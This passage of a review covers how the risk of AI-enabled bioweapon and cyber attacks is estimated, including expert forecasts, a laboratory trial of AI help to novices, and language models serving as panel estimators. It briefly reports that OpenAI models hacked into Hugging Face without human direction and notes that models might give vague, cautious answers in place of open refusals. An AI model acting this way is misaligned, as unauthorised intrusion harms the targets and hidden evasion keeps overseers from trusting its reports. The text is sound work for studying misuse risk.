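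He puts expected deaths at 2,000 a year without the AI coaching and 14,000 with it. These are medians from a simulation, and the 90% range for the first figure is 146 to 35,000. A government weighing expected deaths against the cost of a safeguard needs the average, which is about four times the median if the results roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. That would mean around 8,000 deaths a year without the coaching and 58,000 with it.

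Righetti advised his eleven reviewers to spend about five hours each on their estimates. Their medians gave a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, somewhat below his own estimate. Individual answers differed much more, and for some factors one reviewer's 90% range lay entirely outside another's. The reviewers' range also widened along the chain, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and about a thousand for deaths.

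The subject experts' median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, although nothing in the scenario made epidemics less deadly. The organisers summarised each output separately, so the two medians probably came from different people, and the four figures don't form one coherent view.

Righetti's results fit well with the institute's. His 0.15% is below the institute's 0.3%, as it should be, because a lone attacker is one of several possible causes of a human-caused epidemic. With capable AI, his 1.05% is likewise below the institute's 1.5%. But the two sources are not independent. Righetti co-wrote *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, used its results as evidence for several of his factors, and chose his superforecasters from its participants on the institute's recommendation. His reviewers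 had also read his reasoning before answering. The match is some evidence that the figures are consistent, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

The remaining 0.15% has to cover organised groups, states and, if "human-caused" includes them, laboratory accidents. If accidents or state programmes are the main danger, either Righetti's baseline is too high or the institute's is too low.

### What counts as a catastrophe

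Broader surveys of AI risk produce much higher probability estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to unemployment. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took additional measures.

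The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers questions the panel answered in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

| Source | Event | Period | Median or mean estimate |
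|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | One year | 0.15%; 1.05% with AI coaching |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | One year | 0.3%; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
| Halstead and Righetti, experts | A worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | One year | About 12%; 41% with elite exploits |
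| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | Five years | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | 62% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | To 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow; 1% if rapid |

The length of the period explains only a little of this gap. Over five years, the biology experts' annual estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% become 1.5% and about 7%. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a probability of more than 10%, even with practical safeguards in place.

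Their definition of "catastrophic" covered harm that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Righetti, following a US government figure, values a life at about $8.75 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to almost $9 trillion, nearly 90 times the financial threshold. Ten worms like NotPetya would together meet the financial threshold even if they killed no one.

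This probably explains why environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10% with safeguards in place. Few experts probably expected a million deaths from AI-driven inequality by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion is easy to imagine in a world economy of more than $100 trillion. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture, and that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

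The answer format may have raised the figures too. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, the highest being "catastrophic". Someone with no idea what to expect might spread it evenly, putting 20% on "catastrophic". The panel's figure for dangerous capabilities, the risk it rated most severe, was 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high estimates can raise, while most of the other studies report medians.

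The experts don't seem to have considered their 24 answers together. If 18 of the risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the other six each had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 89%. The risks overlap heavily, so the combined chance implied by the answers is lower. Still, a panel that first estimated the chance of any AI catastrophe and then divided it among 24 causes would very likely have given each a smaller probability.

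The standing panel's estimates depended heavily on the threshold, even though the same people answered. The median expert gave the smaller event a 62% chance of happening by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median by 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% gives roughly 16% over about five years, which is close to many of Saeri and colleagues' figures. One study required only 50 deaths and the other a million, but both accepted $100 billion in damage as an alternative, which probably explains why the estimates are similar.

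Neither survey gives a separate estimate for misuse. The standing panel most often expected its smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 62% as the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack.

The panel's most concrete question about crime drew the smallest estimate of AI's effect. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expected the figure for 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid. The worm survey's experts, by contrast, expected AI to multiply damage more than fourfold. Part of the difference is that the FBI's total is mostly everyday crime, which needs no elite exploit. But the FBI question's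 forecasters also had a published series to extend, and they know that the FBI will publish the next number.

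## How expert judgements fared against outcomes

Most of the panels' estimates can never be checked against outcomes in the way a forecast of the FBI's figures can. But experts have made a few predictions on closely related matters whose outcomes are now known. They overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. AI also matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than most of them had predicted.

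### The laboratory trial

The first prediction was about the Active Site trial, which ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial in full. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 participants also had the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

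Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, some of them irrelevant, but nobody told them what to use or how. The staff who judged the samples didn't know whether they came from the group with AI or the group without it. The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that can't replicate by itself. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

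The trial had too few successes to estimate AI's effect precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both AI cutting novices' chances of success by about three-quarters and AI more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

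The separate tasks are a bit more informative. People with AI succeeded more often than those without it at growing cells (69% against 55%) and producing the virus (18% against 12%), and slightly less often at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). None of these differences was statistically significant. An analysis pooling all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core, estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so the 21 results are far from independent.

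### What the forecasters expected

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before anyone knew them. The table also shows the success rates that the trial's designers assumed when they chose its sample size.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 22 points | 2.1 |
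| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point | 0.79 |

Chance can't plausibly explain why the forecasts for the AI group were too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group is much less clearly wrong, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

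The forecasters also overestimated the uplift in percentage points, but their estimate is consistent with the trial when expressed as a ratio. They expected AI to add 15 points to the success rate, while the trial's data are consistent with anything from about 10 points in favour of the internet alone to about 7 points in favour of AI. As a ratio, the overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.3, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. A risk model could therefore multiply a low baseline by 2.3 without conflicting with the trial, but could not add 15 points to it.

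The virologists were furthest off on both success rates, mostly because they expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. Perhaps they were thinking of students they had trained, who could ask someone for help. But the ratio between their two medians was the closest to the result. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors writes that novices' unaided ability had been a major point of disagreement, and that the trial helped to establish it. If experts can be that wrong about a baseline and still estimate uplift reasonably well, this supports SaferAI's practice of telling its panels the baseline.

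The differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain. The clearest difference is in the forecasts for the AI group, where the virologists' median was 40% and everyone else's was 20%. Its p-value was 0.065, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 6.5% of the time if virologists answered like everyone else. Comparing superforecasters with all domain experts gave p-values of 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet-only group. These tests compare averages, so a few extreme answers could have hidden a real difference between typical members. When Parry and colleagues resampled their data many times, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the resamples.

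The superforecasters' win is also limited evidence of skill, because people who habitually give low numbers look skilled whenever a result comes in low, and one trial can't separate the habit from the skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters did worse on the AI progress outcomes that did occur, giving them an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from domain experts, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. That comparison has the opposite bias, because counting only the things that happened favours whoever gives high probabilities.

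### How the result changed estimates of epidemic risk

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 26 of the 65 (40%) lowered their estimate, although Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most did. Another 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus by much more, which suggests that they don't see unskilled people as the main source of the risk.

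How accurately people forecast the trial had little to do with their views on the risk. Parry and colleagues ranked everyone on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Before they learned the results, their median probability for the outbreak was 0.18%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.73%, a more than seventyfold range. Using the 12 as proxy questions and counting only the top 15 forecasters would have lowered the median from 0.3% to 0.18% and left that range of disagreement.

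### The same AI systems at a computer

In February 2026, the same month as the trial's results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a large benefit from language models in computer-based work. Novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores available, novices with language models beat experts who had used only the internet.

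Participants in both studies used much the same AI systems, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so progress in AI can't explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from how well people did without AI. More than half of the internet-only group in the laboratory grew cells, so AI could not have doubled that success rate, whereas very low scores on hard questions could rise fourfold.

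The computer-based study was also a less strict experiment. Ten participants without a science background did most of the written tasks, alternating between having AI and not having it, and another 47 typically did one computing task each. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the novices' wins over them less impressive. Still, only a very large flaw could explain all of a fourfold advantage.

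Another explanation is that written tests leave out the novice user. The test writer supplies the right technical terms and the relevant facts, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice what matters and describe it. Novices also have trouble recognising wrong answers. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to AI never uploaded an image for it to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

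Zhang and colleagues found that even on written tests, language models working alone often did better than novices using them. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores on it of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with AI and 55% to 61% for the latest AI systems alone. The latest systems scored higher than the novices with AI partly because the novices used older systems.

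Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, use participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI to trace many failures in the trial's DNA task to a choice people could make entirely on a screen. Their reading differs from that of the many people who took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on skills nobody can learn from text. The task began with choosing the right pieces from a supplied collection. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. But many had asked for both right and wrong pieces, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt. Another four used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did.

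Hands-on skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it first seemed, with a success rate of 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who choose correctly tend to be more careful at the bench too. But if all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the AI systems of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

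Their reanalysis comes from the research institute RAND and SecureBio, the non-profit that created the virology test. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology could gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

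A repeat with newer systems would help to settle this. Active Site committed to running one in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, but no large repeat seems to have appeared by late 2026. The newer evidence is mostly simulation and developers' own judgement. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can complete by itself. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the system could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon.

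After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected little success in a repeat of the trial. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. The forecasters had seen both the trial's results and one another's forecasts, and either could explain the agreement. If wrong advice was holding novices back and newer systems give better advice, 7% may well be too low because the panel overcorrected for the 2025 result.

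### Tests that AI passed early

The second prediction comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 epidemic survey, in which participants estimated both the risk under each AI capability and when AI would reach it. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected this after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

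That same summer, participants in the Active Site trial could use o3, among other systems. Although o3 matched top virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments, it did not measurably help the novices in the trial complete their experiments.

This makes the epidemic survey's conditional estimate look doubtful. The median expert had put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI reached that score, five times their unconditional estimate. AI had already reached it when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel later in 2025, yet the median for 2028 was still 0.3%. The later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate. Either the first panel overestimated the test score's importance or the second didn't take it into account.

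The capability conditions in cybersecurity became outdated just as quickly. When SaferAI ran its malware pilot, an AI system that could solve the hardest Cybench puzzles was hypothetical, and the best score for a system in SaferAI's later work was 55%. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without human direction. By September, Anthropic was comparing its systems on tests such as attacking the Firefox browser, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was the strongest it had released. Systems this capable have almost certainly passed the top of the Cybench scale, which is made of contest puzzles, probably within about eighteen months of the pilot.

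Systems able to solve all of Cybench almost certainly exist now, so the experts' answers about AI that can do the hardest task on the scale are no longer about a hypothetical system. But nobody has counted how often criminals who use such systems succeed, so the pilot panel's estimate of 40% to 65% remains unchecked. The panel also assumed full access, whereas Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and blocks many requests to the public version. The panel gave no estimate for systems that can do more than the hardest task requires.

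### Speed and usefulness

The two cases suggest that panels can underestimate how soon AI will pass a test and overestimate how much an AI that passes it will help a novice. These errors partly cancel in a forecast of risk for a given year. A panel that expects a capability five years too late and thinks it five times as important as it is might still give a sensible figure for 2028. Estimates conditional on a capability avoid the first error, because the expert doesn't have to predict when AI will reach it, but they are still subject to the second. If the laboratory result is typical, conditional estimates will tend to be too high.

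This result may not be typical of cyberattacks. Most of the work in a cyberattack happens on a computer, where Zhang and colleagues found large gains, and the criminals SaferAI considers are more skilled than undergraduates attempting a task for the first time. In an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the AI system does the work itself, so it matters much less whether a user can ask good questions or spot a bad answer.

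The evidence for both errors is thin. Panels have misjudged the speed of AI progress in more than one survey, but the claim that they overrate AI's usefulness rests on one trial. Seventy-seven people forecast that trial, but their errors were all measured against the same nine successes, so they amount to little more than one observation. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and its senior author proposes in the METR post running such trials about every six months. At that rate, it would take five years to produce the ten or so results that Cooke's method needs to weight experts by their performance.

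## How language models are made to give estimates

A one-sentence request will nearly always get a probability from a language model, but a slightly different request may produce a different number. Researchers who use language models as estimators therefore fix the procedure in advance, as they do for people. They decide what the model reads, what role it plays, how many answers to collect and how to combine them.

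### SaferAI's estimator

SaferAI's nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than a human panel could give, so Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an estimator. Each estimate takes two prompts.

The first prompt contains a benchmark task, such as a Cybench puzzle with its first solve time. The language model breaks the task into steps and infers what else a system that solves it could probably do and which simple problems that system would still fail. Murray and colleagues added this stage because many benchmark descriptions are only a sentence or a paragraph long, too short to judge a system's general ability from.

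The second prompt contains that analysis along with the attacker, the target, the attack step and the baseline. The language model then has to:

1. restate the analysis and criticise it;
2. set the lowest and highest plausible success rates;
3. weigh the arguments and choose a value;
4. check the value as a ratio to the baseline, as a difference from it and against real-world experience, and change it if it looks wrong;
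5. give a final probability, a range, its confidence in the range and a short reason.

The output has the same four numbers as an answer from a human expert under the IDEA protocol.

To get varied answers, SaferAI runs the procedure with five invented expert roles, using profiles written by another language model. One is a "Red Team Operator", who leads simulated attacks on large companies and focuses on what works in practice. An earlier study had used 50 brief roles, including a macroeconomist, but SaferAI chose five detailed ones in cybersecurity to save time and money. Each role answers once, and the result is the mean of the five answers. When SaferAI simulates a whole attack, it draws from one role's answers at a time, as it does with human experts. SaferAI does not run a second round because doing so in early trials did not significantly change the quality of the estimates.

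SaferAI also uses the prompts to advise the language model that it has been overconfident in the past, that mistakes by the attackers' AI make failure more likely, and that AI abilities in different areas tend to go together. The warning about mistakes probably lowers the estimates, and the remark about abilities probably raises them. It would be easy to measure these effects by leaving out one piece of advice at a time.

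Finally, one cybersecurity expert checked all the uplift values for implausible ones. A reviewer can catch an absurd number, but is much less likely to notice that hundreds of numbers are all slightly too low, because each looks reasonable by itself. SaferAI's exercise with falsified values only weakly supports this kind of review, because it used baseline probabilities that people had prepared, not a language model's estimates of uplift.

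### A panel with a mediator

Lorenz and Fritz keep the rounds of a Delphi study and fill every place with a language model, including the facilitator's. They write one panellist's answer as:

q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)

The language model M estimates a quantity Q, such as the success rate at the malware step, for each of the k members of a panel. For member j in round r, M receives Q, the evidence E that the researchers supply, the member's role πⱼ, and the feedback from the previous round, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾. It returns q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾, that member's estimate of Q. F⁽⁰⁾ is empty because there is no feedback before the first round.

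When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's two human studies, a language model played five panellists over two rounds, in roles that included a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. For each puzzle in the malware study, the panellists first answered separately and gave reasons. A mediator, also played by the model, received the answers without names and wrote a neutral summary of the spread and the main arguments, without recommending a value. The panellists then revised or confirmed their estimates. Each puzzle took 11 calls to the model, so the five puzzles took 55. With GPT-5.1, the whole study took five minutes and cost $1.69.

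The researchers take the mean of the final answers, or the median where the answers are skewed. For a study of sea-level rise, in which panellists gave percentiles, they used an equal-weight version of Cooke's method.

In these repeated studies, each panellist also had a record of its own answers to earlier questions, which the formula leaves out. Because of this record, the order of the questions could affect the results.

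### Four language models and a search engine

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard of forecasts that language models update every week. The models directly forecast outcomes such as epidemics and cyber incidents, not the steps of an attack.

The institute uses the four eligible language models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each family (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). At the launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Two families can evidently belong to one company, so the four models may share more errors than models from four different developers would.

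Each language model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short reason and its main sources. The questions cover periods from six months to the rest of the century and several levels of harm. Either deaths or equivalent damage can meet a threshold, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The institute publishes the four forecasts and their unweighted median, which is the midpoint of the middle two.

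AIRO also collects risk forecasts that are conditional on AI capabilities. Each language model first forecasts the top score on the index six months ahead. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming the score is higher or lower than its median forecast. In one version, it assumes the score equals the 75th percentile of its own forecast, which it gives a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, and the institute reports how much the risk forecast rises. The four models' 75th percentiles can differ, so they don't necessarily assume the same AI progress.

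A weekly dashboard makes changes in the median easy to see, but they are harder to interpret because they can come from news, chance, or a new release replacing one of the four language models.

### Roles matter less than the language model

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the role and the language model each affect the answers, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the ransomware study. In the first round, answers from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while answers from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. The 2.4 points may overstate the effect of roles, since a model can give different answers when it plays the same role twice. On the malware question, replacing the five specialists with five identical superforecasters changed the panel's estimates by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus.

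The gap between language models is much wider for quantities. One question asked how many criminal groups would attempt the attack if AI could solve the hardest task, with a baseline of 10. The GPT-5.1 panel's median was 27 and the Opus panel's was 175. For attempts per group, with a baseline of 200, the medians were 310 and 900. Multiplying each panel's two medians gives about 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus, nearly 19 times as many. In their written reasons, both panels named the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but they set very different maximums, and the reasons don't explain why.

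By the second round, mediation had narrowed the gap between roles from 2.4 points to 0.5, but the gap between language models had only gone from 4.8 to 4.4. Mediation could do little about the second gap because each panel ran on a single language model and had no access to the other panel's answers. Someone who saw only one panel's final answers would think the matter nearly settled, although using a different language model would have changed those answers by much more than the remaining gap between roles. Lorenz and Fritz therefore consider the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. SaferAI's estimator has no mediator to narrow its spread, but it also uses only one language model, so it can't show the disagreement between models, which is the larger source.

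### One ambiguous question

Mediation can also remove a correct answer. One ransomware question asked for the average ransom, and the background sheet stated that victims pay 30% of the time and that those who pay give $550,000. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, and the human experts read it that way. But with each language model, four of the five panellists started from about $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000.

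The fifth Opus panellist read the question correctly and estimated $575,000 for the easiest task. The mediator noted in its summary that one estimate was much higher than the others, and in the second round this panellist cut its estimate to $275,000 on the grounds that it had been an outlier. The fifth GPT-5.1 panellist kept its answer and pointed out that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

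Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to make clear that it assumed payment, and every panellist's starting estimate was within 6% of $550,000. One ambiguous phrase in the earlier wording had lowered most of the starting estimates by a factor of more than three. This is probably the best measurement so far of how sensitive such estimates are to wording.

They found the cause in the reasoning traces, the text that a language model produces before its answer. The 30% didn't appear in the reasons that the Opus panellists submitted with their estimates, so a reviewer who read only the estimates and reasons could easily have missed the mistake.

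### Memory and chance

Letting panellists refer to their earlier answers keeps related estimates consistent, but a misreading can carry over from one question to the next. Starting each question in a fresh context prevents that but makes the estimates somewhat less consistent. Lorenz and Fritz treat this as a design choice, and nobody seems to have tested the two options side by side.

SaferAI's results suggest that asking about each task separately may lead to inconsistent estimates. Each of its prompts describes a single task, and the language model sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one. These estimates are inconsistent if an AI system that solves the harder task also solves the easier one. The human experts' risk estimates rose steadily with task difficulty, perhaps partly because they saw all the tasks together. Murray and colleagues also suggest that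 the language model's estimates may reflect the tasks' difficulty more accurately than SaferAI's ranking does.

A language model's estimate also depends partly on chance. SaferAI set temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, to 1.0 to make the answers more varied. There seems to be no published comparison of temperatures for misuse estimates, but Kauk (2026) shows how much answers to a different question can vary between runs. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, he asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. Lasting differences between models and settings accounted for 54% of the variation among single answers, and chance accounted for the rest. Averaging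 five answers raised the share from lasting differences to 85%. SaferAI asks each role only once, so a difference between two roles may be almost entirely due to chance.

### Supplied evidence and web search

SaferAI and Lorenz and Fritz both give the model a fixed package of evidence, so they can change one item and repeat the study. Lorenz and Fritz did this with the sea-level study, adding measurements from after 2018 that showed almost no ice loss beyond the earlier trend. GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. The direction makes sense, but Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change was right.

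Web search gives a language model newer information, but the evidence that it improves forecasts is indirect. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that bots with more research services scored better in an autumn 2025 tournament (correlation 0.42), though no single search service gave a significant advantage. People who pay for many services probably also build better bots in other ways. The tournament's questions also had answers that became known, whereas a search cannot find the success rate of a hypothetical attack.

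The more a language model reads, the harder it is to tell which item moved its estimate. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, have the language model judge each item alone and leave the combining to a formula:

P(θ | E) ∝ P₀(θ) × P₁(e₁ | θ) × … × Pₙ(eₙ | θ)

Here θ is the unknown answer and P₀(θ) is its probability before any evidence. Each later term is the probability of seeing one item of evidence if θ were the answer. Suppose an event starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and two news reports are each three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. The odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. If both reports rely on the same source, the method keeps only one, and the result is 25%.

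This method did better on most measures than asking for one overall estimate from the same evidence, when tested on questions with checkable answers. It would let readers of a misuse estimate remove one benchmark result and recalculate, but nobody seems to have used it for that yet.

### Refusals

Developers train language models to refuse to help with attacks, and a question about the steps of a biological attack can look like a request for help. If models answered the mild questions and refused the alarming ones, the missing answers would distort a panel's results. None of the three groups seems to have published a refusal rate.

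Kauk's study asked a much less sensitive question, about extinction, and roughly 1.2% of requests at most were refused. Of his 3,330 requests, 110 produced no usable answer, and 70 of those were technical failures. That leaves at most 40 refusals, unless a provider's filter caused some of the technical failures. Refusals are probably a bigger problem for questions about laboratory steps, because developers have most reason to block those answers, whereas a question about extinction requires no technical detail.

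Researchers can at least see when a language model refuses to answer a sensitive question. The model could instead give a vague reason and a cautious number, and they could not tell this from the number alone.

### Answers already in the training data

If a language model's training data include a panel's published estimates, the model's agreement with that panel means little. Lorenz and Fritz avoided this problem for the two cybersecurity studies because the models' training data end before the human estimates were published. The training data of GPT-5.1 end in September 2024 and those of Opus 4.1 in January 2025, while the human estimates appeared in March and December 2025. Lorenz and Fritz can't rule out the problem for the sea-level study, which dates from 2019.

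They also checked whether the language models had memorised AI systems' Cybench scores, which the study used as proxy questions. When recalling scores without supporting information, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Opus by 13.4. With information about other systems, the errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9 points, so memory can't explain most of the accuracy. The check did not test whether the models had memorised experts' estimates.

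The timing argument is weaker for newer language models, because those from 2026 may well have the SaferAI panels' answers in their training data, and any with web access can look them up. To rule this out, researchers now need either an older language model without web access or a human panel whose answers are unpublished.

### Judging systems like themselves

In Kauk's study, 241 language models also estimated the danger of AI in general. Their median probability of extinction or permanent loss of power was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, their median was 5% and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Of the language models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably echo published opinion and developers' training choices, in which case they amount to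 far fewer than 241 independent opinions.

More expensive language models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. Kauk's fitted line rises from 7.0% for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those costing $16. More reasoning hardly changed the best estimate, but the top of the stated range was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at medium.

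None of this shows whether language models understate or overstate the danger of systems like themselves, because nobody knows the right answer. They may understate it if developers train them to sound reassuring, or overstate it if their training text is full of warnings. A capable model might also have useful information about its own abilities. Kauk cites research in which models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. His question is also only loosely related to misuse, since hardly any of the models chose malicious use as the most likely cause.

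Researchers could test whether a language model's estimates depend on whose AI system it is judging. They would describe the same system to it under the model's own name, under a competitor's name and with no name, then compare its estimates of how much the system would help an attacker. No such test seems to exist for misuse. SaferAI avoids part of this possible bias because its capability conditions describe a hypothetical AI system, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had to judge how useful a language model is to a criminal.

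## Criteria for comparing human and model judgements

Since the malware question has no checkable answer, researchers compare language models with expert panels using several tests, each of which can reveal only some faults. Lorenz and Fritz require a reliable estimator to do well on similar questions with known answers and to respond sensibly to evidence. They count well-argued reasons and agreement with experts only as supporting evidence. Researchers can also test coherence by checking whether an estimator's answers are logically compatible with one another, which doesn't require knowing the true answers.

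### Scores for questions with known answers

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by stating a probability they don't believe.

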